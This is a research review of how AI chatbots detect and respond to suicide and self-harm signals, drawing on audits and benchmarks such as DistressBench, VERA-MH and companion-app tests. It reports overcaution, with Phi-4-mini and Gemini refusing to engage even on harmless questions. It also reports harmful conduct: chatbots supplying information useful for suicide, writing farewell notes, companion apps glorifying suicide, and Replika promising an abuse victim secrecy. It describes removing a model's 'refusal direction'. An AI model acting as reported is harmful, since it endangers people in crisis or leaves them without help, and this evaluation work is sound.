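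### A question answered literally

Sometimes a warning sign is apparent only when the reader connects two parts of a message. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, includes a message in which a user mentions having just lost a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. A model that sympathizes about the job and then answers the question accurately has handled each part competently but missed the possible suicide risk.

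The researchers tested GPT-4o and several Llama models directly, with instructions based on clinical guidelines. In some runs, they placed the message after 50 or more turns of a real therapy transcript in which the client had suicidal thoughts. When given part of a transcript, GPT-4o said it was sorry and suggested contacting a mental health professional, but still gave the information. Because it suggested professional help, it probably had not missed the distress. The largest Llama 3.1 model also gave the information, while the smaller ones did not. Across the study's two prompts about suicidal ideation, models responded appropriately about 80% of the time.

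Moore and colleagues also tried the message on five consumer chatbots. Noni, a purpose-built chatbot from the support platform 7 Cups, gave the information, as did a "Therapist" character on Character.AI. Pi, Serena and a "Therapist" in OpenAI's GPT Store did not. About 40% of Noni's replies were appropriate, the lowest share of the five, but the researchers sent each chatbot only ten prompts, most of them about other symptoms such as delusions.

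The scoring for this message was crude because the grader checked only whether the reply supplied the information. A model that refused for an unrelated reason would pass, while one that asked whether the user was safe and then answered would fail. A therapist would probably ask, because most people who lose a job are not suicidal and the user's question could be innocent.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from different tests. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations after an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. In the safeguarding test, the two Claude models handled scattered signs far better than the other four models, which included GPT-5.5. So some newer models, but not all, seem able to connect separate remarks. Repeating the job-loss question would prove little, because Moore and colleagues published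 it and it may be in newer models' training data.

### A crisis banner that reacted to the wrong details

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, in January 2026. It is supposed to show a banner with the 988 crisis line when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of it in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, the team wrote 60 medical scenarios in 21 specialties and had three physicians rate the urgency of each. They ran every scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, for 960 interactions in total. They tested the product and not just the model, so the results cover the banner too.

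Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about patients with suicidal thoughts. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the physician Kenny Lin quotes the paper's main example, in which the banner appeared for a patient who had not thought about a method of suicide but did not appear for one who had considered a specific method. Considering a method raises a person from level 2 to level 3 on the C-SSRS, so the banner should have been more likely to appear for the second patient.

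A second example, which Ramaswamy described in an interview quoted by Medical Brief, complicates that account. A 27-year-old patient mentioned a method, and the banner appeared every time when he described only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal lab results and left his words unchanged, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. If his words really were the same, the lab results suppressed the banner in this case, and his mention of a method did not. With only 14 vignettes, it is difficult to tell which details mattered in the others. The 16 attempts also concern a single patient, so they show that the failure was consistent for him but not how common it is.

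Researchers testing from outside can't see why the banner disappeared. The software may score the message as a whole, so that a block of routine medical data makes it resemble an ordinary health question. But normal lab results are not evidence that someone is safe from suicide.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design didn't reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company also said that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, had given only a limited number of users access, and was still working on safety.

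The objection somewhat weakens the study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure comes from four vignettes, each in 16 versions. The prompts also required a one-letter answer from four options and barred clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of those vignettes to six other models, which under-rated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompts and 50% of the time when answering patient-style messages in prose.

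The objection is much weaker against the banner findings. A banner should respond to what the user has already written, without needing a follow-up question. The exam-like prompts might have made it appear less often overall, but they can't explain why it stopped appearing when the researchers added lab results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models without the app, so their results neither support nor undermine the banner findings.

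### Public posts and private talk

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) notes that LLMs learn mostly from text on the internet, including books, websites, posts and comments. Researchers who study self-harm signals also rely on public posts. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) used posts from X and from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the conversations in MHDash also began as social media posts. People who write in a suicide forum have already made the subject clear, so a classifier trained on their posts might have had no examples of someone making a bleak remark while asking for help with a budget.

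This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the posts they used may underrepresent indirect expressions of distress and disclosures that develop over several messages. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to train the same classifier once on public posts and once on private conversations, then compare the two versions on new private conversations. Few researchers can get access to private conversations, for good privacy reasons.

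Chatbots may also miss signals in languages they weren't tested in. Li and colleagues tested only English, and they warn that people express suicidal ideation differently across languages and cultures. Saltz and Leibowicz also concentrate on English and the United States, where most of the prominent AI companies are based. Yet they cite a WHO figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, which this research barely covers. A chatbot tested in English may not work as well there.

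Dialects and teenage slang raise a similar problem within English. "I'm dead" usually means that something is funny, so a detector that takes slang literally will raise false alarms, and one that learns to ignore such phrases may miss the teenager who means it. Slang also changes quickly, and a model can't know phrases that became popular after its training. The conversational model probably understood the Ash user's private code because the user had explained it to the chatbot beforehand, but teenagers are unlikely to explain their slang. How much less accurate detection is for dialect and slang remains an open question, and it matters because suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29.

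### When the user plays it down

Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid crisis lines because they don't want to be put in an involuntary psychiatric hold. A user who suspects a chatbot might alert someone has the same reason to say they're fine.

Two experiments in general medicine suggest how much this could affect a chatbot's advice. In one, which tested ChatGPT Health, some versions of the scenarios included someone playing down the patient's symptoms. This multiplied the odds of a shift toward less urgent care by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If the product would otherwise have given less urgent advice 10% of the time, that increase would raise the rate to about 57%.

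The other experiment, which Lin summarizes, shows that chatbots perform worse when users leave things out. Researchers gave 1,298 British adults detailed medical scenarios and assigned some of them to consult a chatbot. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when the researchers entered the full scenarios, but only 34% when participants described them in their own words, often because the participants hadn't provided enough information. These participants had no reason to hide anything, so someone deliberately concealing suicidal thoughts would presumably tell the chatbot even less.

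Neither experiment tested users who deny suicidal thoughts, so the results don't directly apply to them. Clinicians also hear false denials, but they may have the patient's records, a worried relative, or the patient's appearance to check the denial against. A chatbot usually has only the user's words. Saltz and Leibowicz add that most AI systems have no safe way to ask for someone's medical history that complies with US privacy law.

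### Recognizing risk and responding badly

Goel and colleagues directly tested the difference between noticing a signal and acting on it. They gave eight models posts about suicidal ideation or self-harm from three datasets, sometimes with a label describing the post's content and sometimes with a response protocol written with clinicians. The protocol covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety, and point the person toward support. Another LLM checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, agreeing uncritically, or giving inaccurate information. The researchers counted a reply as risky if it had any of them.

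Failing to notice does not seem to be the whole problem, because on the Reddit posts the labels made risky replies significantly more common in four of the eight models and less common in none. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals to engage fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the posts from X, Gemma 3 27B ignored people's distress less often with labels, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The protocol worked much better. Even without labels, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 comparisons (one for each model on each dataset).

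The researchers also looked inside some of the models to find out why they refused. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Goel and colleagues took the average list for harmful requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a "refusal direction", which shows how the model's internal state differs when it is about to refuse. They then removed that direction from the model's internal state as it processed each post:

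h′ = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the model's internal list of numbers, d is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · d measures how much of h lies along d. Subtracting the part along d leaves the rest of h unchanged. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that refused more often than the others, explicitly refused between 20% and 31% of the disclosures, depending on the dataset, before the subtraction and less than 1% after it.

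The same internal mechanism that blocks harmful requests also seems to make a model turn away people who say they are suicidal. But removing it raised the share of Phi-4-mini's replies to the Reddit posts that were risky from 45% to 71%, and the model mentioned suicide or self-harm less often. Like the labels, removing the mechanism got the model to engage but did not teach it what to say.

Every post used to test the protocol concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a model could have raised suicide with every user without lowering its score. Before putting such a protocol into an app, a developer would need to check how it affects ordinary conversations.

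The gap also appears in *Large language models for late-life depression*, which compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The chatbots fully recognized the warning signs in 80%, 70% and 57% of the relevant replies, respectively. But in the 30 replies per chatbot that called for a crisis response, only 40%, 27% and 13% gave a complete one. The two measures cover different numbers of replies, so they don't show exactly how often a chatbot recognized a crisis and then mishandled it.

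Some apparent failures to act may come from the scoring, because a grader who has to choose one category can't give much credit for the rest of the advice. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues' models answered in prose, every reply scored as under-rating an emergency still told the patient to get care that day. Most replies to these cases also named conditions for going straight to an emergency department.

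### How often would a person have noticed?

When a chatbot misses a remark that signals self-harm, it should be compared with a person reading the same conversation. Developers can fairly reply that people miss many cases too, but clinicians' poor record at predicting self-harm does little to support this, because predicting self-harm is a different task from recognizing a remark that signals it.

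Moore and colleagues gave their prompts to 16 human therapists, who responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model averaged below 80%. Those averages cover delusions, mania and other symptoms as well as suicidal ideation, so the gap on suicide alone could be larger or smaller. *Applications of large language models in psychiatry* reports that GPT-3.5 often underestimated suicide risk, but that GPT-4's ratings were similar to those of mental health professionals. Rating risk on request is easier than noticing it unprompted, however, because the request specifies what to look for.

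Written cases also leave out much of what makes real conversations difficult, and some may favor the models. *Potential of ChatGPT in youth mental health emergency triage* (Thotapalli, Yilanli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 models with clinicians on 22 written cases of psychiatric emergencies, which the researchers had first drafted using ChatGPT. Human judgments of urgency also vary. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician about 15 disputed medical replies, the physician's judgment of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six.

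The Ash audit comes closer to a fair comparison because it used real conversations. But it treated the clinicians' judgment as correct, so it couldn't reveal a signal that the chatbot caught and the clinicians missed. In a better study, trained crisis volunteers and chatbots would read the same conversations without being told that suicide was the subject, and researchers would compare both groups' judgments with what the users later said they had meant.

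Even if people and chatbots missed the same share of signals, their mistakes would be distributed differently. A clinician's blind spot affects their own patients, and a colleague may not share it. If a chatbot's crisis banner disappears when a message contains normal lab results, it could fail every user who pastes them in, until the developer finds the fault and fixes it for everyone.

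## How well do chatbots perform in tests, and can the tests be trusted?

In recent tests, most leading general-purpose assistants recognize an overt statement of suicidal intent and rarely encourage it. They do less well with hints, and they often leave out a step that clinicians wanted, such as asking whether the person is thinking of suicide. Companion chatbots do much worse. Much of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from comparing results that weren't designed to be compared, because researchers have changed their tests almost as often as companies have changed their models.

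### The 2025 audits

In August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski published an audit of 29 chatbots in *Scientific Reports*. They looked for apps whose makers claimed to help people in distress, sent each chatbot prompts based on the C-SSRS that simulated rising risk, and checked for basic safety measures such as giving emergency contact details. None met the full standard and about half met a looser one, so the result depended partly on how strict the standard was. Still, failing to give an emergency number is a serious fault in an app that people download because they feel desperate.

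The same month, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND published a narrower test, covered in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer could be, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never answered the most dangerous ones. Between those extremes, the risk rating made little difference to whether they answered. Gemini was much less likely to answer, even when the question was harmless.

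Stamatis and colleagues later used this kind of test on Ash. The weakness in both studies is that the test measures only whether the chatbot answered, so it can't distinguish a refusal that leaves the person without support from one that starts a conversation about how they are.

By November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews technology for families, had found that chatbots' responses to suicidal ideation had "improved significantly" because companies had concentrated on it. According to *Teens are turning to AI for support*, an account of the same investigation, the chatbots responded well to explicit statements of crisis but consistently failed with subtler clues. Later tests confirmed this pattern.

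### Noticing without asking

VERA-MH, the scoring guide from Spring Health, is also an automated test. One LLM plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and an LLM judge scores the finished conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated users, with 30 each at low, medium and high risk of suicide and 10 at no risk to check for false alarms. The paper estimates that testing one company's model costs about $220, so a developer could afford to repeat the test before every release.

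The most informative published results come from an earlier version with 10 simulated users, which Bentley and colleagues used to compare the judge with human clinicians. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each conversation. The clinicians faulted the chatbot for failing to notice a risk in only 4 of the 270 ratings. But in 144 (53%), they faulted it for never establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. They faulted it in another 41 (15%) for not giving a valid 24-hour crisis service, and in 10 (4%) for sharing information about suicide methods.

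QPR teaches ordinary people to start by asking directly, and these chatbots skipped that step about half the time. Offering a crisis line without asking doesn't clarify what the person meant by an ambiguous remark.

### Hints and practical tasks

Mpathic, a company that advises AI developers, tests models in longer conversations. In its mPACT benchmark, clinicians write scenarios that include explicit and subtle signs of risk, and trained psychologists hold the conversations with the chatbots. Almost all the models struggled with the subtler signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Using psychologists avoids some of the stiffness of simulated users, although the psychologists are still role-playing a crisis.

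The largest test so far is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. Because old and new models faced the same simulated users, this is the best evidence that models have improved. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models connected users to human support significantly more often than earlier ones. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

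The remaining problems tended to arise when a user presented a request as a task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the writing was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note. A test that checks only whether the reply mentions a crisis line would pass it.

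Requests for fiction about suicide are hard to judge, like the job-loss question that Moore and colleagues used. Many people have good reasons to write such fiction, so a model that refused all of it would fail far more writers than it protected. Transluce calls this a gray area and designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases. Its rates therefore show how models handle hard cases, not the share of real conversations that go wrong.

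### Does recognition lead to help?

In October 2026, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published the most detailed scoring of crisis replies to date. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counselors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation came with its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria. An LLM drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians rewrote 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. Clinicians also weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is:

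score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all criteria)

If a checklist has three criteria with weights of 20, 10 and 10, a reply that meets the first two scores 30/40, or 75%. The researchers tested 25 models directly rather than through their consumer apps. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Model answers that clinicians had edited using the checklist scored 98.7%, which confirms that the criteria are achievable but doesn't show how well clinicians would score without it.

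| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer result in the bottom row deserves little weight, because the drafting software added that criterion to every checklist and clinicians barely agreed on whether replies met it. De-escalation is a more convincing weakness, since the best model scored much higher than the median, which shows that current models can do better.

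In the study's best-known result, when models met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, they still missed at least one criterion for resources 35.3% of the time. Nix (2026) appears to describe this study in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, and writes that the research shows chatbots spot distress well but "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

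That summary makes the failure sound worse than it was. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Multiplying the rate of incomplete replies by the 5.5% that offered no route (0.353 × 0.055) suggests that models never offered a route to human help in about 2% of the cases where they recognized a crisis. In about 6%, the final reply had no route to help, although an earlier one sometimes did. The other failures were mostly generic or incomplete advice, such as a reply that gave a crisis number but left out a safety step the clinician wanted.

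How serious an incomplete reply is depends partly on opinion. The researchers showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies next to one that met the missing criterion, without revealing the criterion. Models preferred their own reply, but could identify the better one once given the criterion, in cases that accounted for 85% of the lost weight. Models often favor their own writing, so this is weak evidence that the clinicians were wrong. But it does suggest that better detection alone wouldn't close the gap, and that developers would have to change what models treat as a good reply.

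Scores hardly varied with urgency, from 70.0% when the user was planning suicide to 71.9% when the user was already acting. This result is harder to excuse because a person in more danger needs a different reply. On this evidence, the typical model doesn't get better at replying as the danger increases.

### Companion chatbots in a crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared companion chatbots with general-purpose assistants under the same conditions. They used the public apps and created six simulated users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each with two versions, one at the stage of passive suicidal thoughts and the other with an explicit plan. Each chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5.4 judged every turn for nine kinds of harmful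 behavior.

| Chatbot | Kind | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
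| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

The nine behaviors range from minimizing someone's distress to giving information about methods, so a count of five in one conversation could be the same mild fault repeated. But the most serious ones were also common. In 170 of the 240 companion conversations with a user who had a plan (71%), the chatbot glorified suicide, moved the user toward acting, or gave information about methods. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviors per conversation at the first stage to 18 at the second. GPT-5.5 improved when the user had a plan, as a safe system should. Its share of conversations with five or more harmful behaviors fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

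The averages overstate how cleanly companion and general-purpose chatbots differ. General-purpose assistants averaged 5.0 harmful behaviors per conversation and companions 15.1, but Grok averaged 12.0 and accounts for more than half of the general-purpose total. Grok recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, so its failures were mostly in what it did next. At the other end of the table, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 (12 conversations versus 20) could easily be chance.

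Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the companion apps' failures come from the underlying models, the instructions that define each character, or the design of the product. Whatever the cause, the "Therapist" character did no better than a character written to be a bully, although someone who picks a character by its label would reasonably expect it to do better.

### What the companies measure themselves

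AI companies run self-harm tests on their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models had trouble with them, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails its users.

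These figures help track one company's progress on its own test, but they are nearly useless for comparing companies, because each company picks its own conversations, writes its own standard and runs its own judge. The clinicians OpenAI hired agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so a score of 91% against any single standard is less precise than it looks.

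### Can a language model play a person at risk?

Nearly all the 2026 results depend on simulated users, and the evidence for their realism is mixed. Clinicians in the VERA-MH validation study gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems but 3 for the way they communicated, and noticed that the users tended to repeat themselves. Belli and colleagues report that early versions of the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, which the team corrected with new instructions.

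Simulated users also don't reliably hint at suicidal thoughts when told to. Bentley and colleagues instructed each one to be guarded, moderate or open, but the clinicians' ratings of the conversations matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. With three levels, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. So the finding that chatbots almost never missed a risk is weak evidence about guarded users, who are the ones a chatbot is most likely to miss.

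The simulated users also tended to seem less at risk than intended. Clinicians' ratings differed from the intended risk level in 59 cases, and were lower in 53 of them. A chatbot that didn't press such a user to call for help may have responded sensibly to the user's messages, even if the user was scripted to be in danger.

Researchers have tried other approaches, each with a drawback. Rein and colleagues used fixed messages written by clinicians, which should sound more human. But the user's second message is the same whatever the chatbot said first, so the scripted user can't calm down, take offense or start to open up in response. Transluce adjusted its simulated users with anonymized patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which seems the most promising approach, but it needs the companies' cooperation. The Ash audit avoided the problem by using real conversations, but outsiders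 can't check the transcripts.

Even the standard for realism is unclear. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. A clinician might therefore mark a realistic message as unrealistic.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

LLM judges have held up better than simulated users. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

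α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or about 17%. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time. Comparing the two rates gives an alpha of 0.77. The judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, and three other LLMs scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

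The judge's 0.81 does not mean it is better than a clinician, because a majority view is less affected by individual quirks and so is easier to agree with. The fairer comparison adds the judge to the group as one more rater, and alpha then barely changes, from 0.77 to 0.76. The judge's overly harsh and overly lenient ratings also roughly cancel out, with GPT-4o rating 22% of the chatbots' behavior as potentially harmful and the clinicians 24%.

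But a judge can be accurate on average and still make errors on individual conversations. Of 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus marked as potentially harmful, each of the four judges missed between 16 and 24. A developer can reasonably use such a judge to compare two versions of a model, but shouldn't rely on it to certify that a particular reply was safe.

Rein and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges. The panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another. Yet one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis when tested as a chatbot. A model's skill as a judge is therefore poor evidence that it is safe with users.

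The comparison with companion apps is less well supported. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but nobody checked GPT-5.4's labels against human ones. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and the companion apps is probably too large for labeling errors to explain. Smaller differences and the exact counts of each behavior need human checking before anyone relies on them.

Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is, which also limits how closely any judge can agree with them. In the VERA-MH study, the most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognized the crisis, because some expected the chatbot to name the distress and others thought it could show recognition in other ways. The 35.3% figure for incomplete help depends on that judgment.

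### Bare models, apps and banners

VERA-MH scores only the text of the model's replies, not pop-ups or any handover to a human. DistressBench also does not test the apps themselves, so a crisis banner in an app might supply some of the resources it counted as missing.

Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared models in the consumer chatbot with the same models reached through the developer's connection. Apart from the banners, it found that the models were not generally safer in the chatbot. This suggests that tests run through the developer's connection are a fair guide to what the same model will write in the app. But it also leaves the banner as the app's main extra protection, and the ChatGPT Health study found that a banner can disappear when a user pastes in normal lab results.

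The finding may not extend to companion apps, where a company gives a model a character and designs the product to keep people talking. The only sensible way to test those is through the app itself, as Liao and colleagues did. That isn't possible for GPT-4o, an older model that is no longer available in its consumer app. Transluce could test it only through the developer interface, so the results may differ from what users experienced at the time.

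### Easy tests and interested testers

Some tests no longer separate good chatbots from bad ones. The median model in DistressBench avoids harmful content 94.5% of the time and avoids moralizing 98.2% of the time, so nearly every model would look safe on a benchmark that used only those two measures. Insel notes that direct questions about suicide didn't separate Ash from ChatGPT either.

Published tests also become less useful as developers train on them, deliberately or not. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its simulated users are public and don't change, so a developer could tune a model to them. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private for this reason.

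Long replies can distort scores too. In DistressBench, longer replies met more criteria, and the top-scoring model wrote the longest, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for the typical model. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line and building a safety plan take words. But 747 words is a lot to read in a crisis, and under the VERA-MH guide, a chatbot rates lower if it offers help in an overwhelming way, so the two tests could score the same reply very differently.

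Many of the testers have a financial interest in the results. Everyone who wrote the VERA-MH validation study works for Spring Health and owns shares in it, and the clinicians who rated the conversations were also its employees. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic for advice on the behavior that mPACT measures. Slingshot AI's comparison favored its own product. In 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, whose benchmark ranks three Meta models at the top.

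None of this shows that the results are wrong. Rein and colleagues found almost the same ranking with a second panel of entirely different judges, and they are releasing half of their conversations with the judges' labels. Spring Health has published its code, conversations and ratings. Transluce is a nonprofit, but it depended on access from three of the companies it tested, and it has published a template of its agreements with them. This openness matters more than a tester's stated independence because it lets skeptics rerun the analysis.

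### Does a better score keep anyone safer?

No published benchmark measures what happens to people after they talk to a chatbot. Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results apply to real conversations and outcomes, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that DistressBench scores correspond to real-world harm. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that a reply's score matches a clinician's overall opinion of it, so DistressBench may not measure quality as clinicians see it.

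The benchmarks are based on the assumption that asking directly, staying supportive and naming a crisis line will help, largely because clinical guidelines recommend doing so. This is a reasonable starting point, but the guidelines come from experience with human helpers. A question that brings relief when a nurse asks it might feel like a scripted check when a chatbot does, and a complete list of resources doesn't help a user who closes the app before finishing it. To find out whether these responses help, a company would have to follow consenting users and record whether they contacted anyone and how they were a few weeks later.

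## Why let the user lead, and what does overriding the user cost?

Benchmarks score a chatbot's reply, but the user decides whether to answer it, argue with it or close the app. User-led navigation deliberately gives people this control. Supporters expect it to make people more willing to talk about suicide and self-harm. Critics worry that it leaves crucial decisions to people whose distress may impair their judgment.

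### What the software can still observe

Users can steer a conversation in at least six ways, and each leaves the software with different evidence about risk.

| Form of control | What the system can still observe | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a menu | Which options the user taps, and when | The user's own words |
| Choosing topics in free text | Everything the user types, including sudden changes of subject | Answers to questions the user steers away from |
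| Setting the tone or persona | The request, and what the user types afterward | Certainty about whether the words are sincere or part of a role |
| Asking again for a different answer | Both requests, if they are in one conversation | The link between them, if the user opens a new chat |
| Declining a suggestion | The refusal, and any reason the user gives | The real reason, if the user keeps it private |
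| Leaving | The last message and the time | Everything that happens next |

A text detector can't detect suicidal thoughts in a user who only taps menu items, because there is no text to analyze. Someone could choose "Trouble sleeping" and then "Breathing exercise" every night for a month while thinking about suicide, and the app would record only a sleep problem. A developer can add a menu option for suicidal thoughts, or a scheduled questionnaire, but both need the user to answer honestly.

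Some users choose the chatbot's persona. Replika offers a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner (Moylan and Doherty, 2025, *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*). People who use general-purpose assistants sometimes ask for a therapist who practices a particular method (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025, *The Agony of Opacity*). That request is useful evidence that the user wants help with something serious. But during a role-play, it is hard to tell whether a bleak line expresses the user's feelings or a character's.

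Repeated attempts at a request within one chat also show that the user badly wants a particular answer. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026), several participants who were asked what they would do if a chatbot pushed back said they would reword the request or start a new conversation. A new chat hides the earlier attempts unless the app carries information over, as OpenAI's safety summaries are supposed to do in ChatGPT.

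A user who declines to call a crisis line may be safe, may have had a bad experience with one, or may be hiding a plan, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. A user who leaves gives the chatbot even less to go on. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused some requests. ChatGPT could not follow up, and Gemini presumably had no record of the earlier exchanges.

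### A disclosure of abuse and a grounding exercise

When an app follows its own path, its reply to a serious disclosure can fail to address what the user said. Moylan and Doherty asked eight practitioners, including crisis line volunteers, trainee psychotherapists and a social worker, to try the Wysa and Replika consumer apps in June and July 2023. Each practitioner played the kind of client they met at work. The social worker played someone experiencing domestic violence, and when she disclosed the abuse, Wysa "wanted to do a grounding exercise", which calms people by directing their attention to their breathing or surroundings.

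Such an exercise can help with panic, but it doesn't show whether the person is safe. A human helper would probably ask first whether the abuser was nearby. The social worker also pointed out that animated images interrupting the chat would be unhelpful to someone facing violence or short of time.

Other practitioners had similar trouble with Wysa. One played a homeless client and got replies that ignored the client's homelessness. A crisis line volunteer played a survivor of child sexual abuse, and the app blurred out the age in the message, the detail that made the disclosure most urgent. Practitioners who raised suicidal thoughts felt they had to be quite direct before either app treated the conversation as a crisis.

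Letting people say whatever they want helps only if the software responds to what they say. The practitioners called Wysa's replies scripted and generic, but Replika's freer conversation was no safer. Replika assured the same social worker that nobody would ever find out about their messages, a dangerous promise to someone whose abuser may search the phone. It also suggested sending selfies. Seven of the practitioners completed a trust questionnaire, and the average scores of 42.7 for Wysa and 38.9 for Replika were too close to show a real difference.

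The study is small, the conversations were mostly short, and the practitioners averaged less than two years' experience. Both apps have changed since 2023. The study illustrates how a scripted path can fail but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Why control might make people safer

In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and concluded that users feel more autonomous and trust a chatbot more when they can choose topics and control the flow. The review covered work published up to 2023, so much of it concerns older and more rigid chatbots. Trust protects people only if the chatbot deserves it. They also advise developers to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to professional help immediately, which is difficult to combine with letting the user choose the topic.

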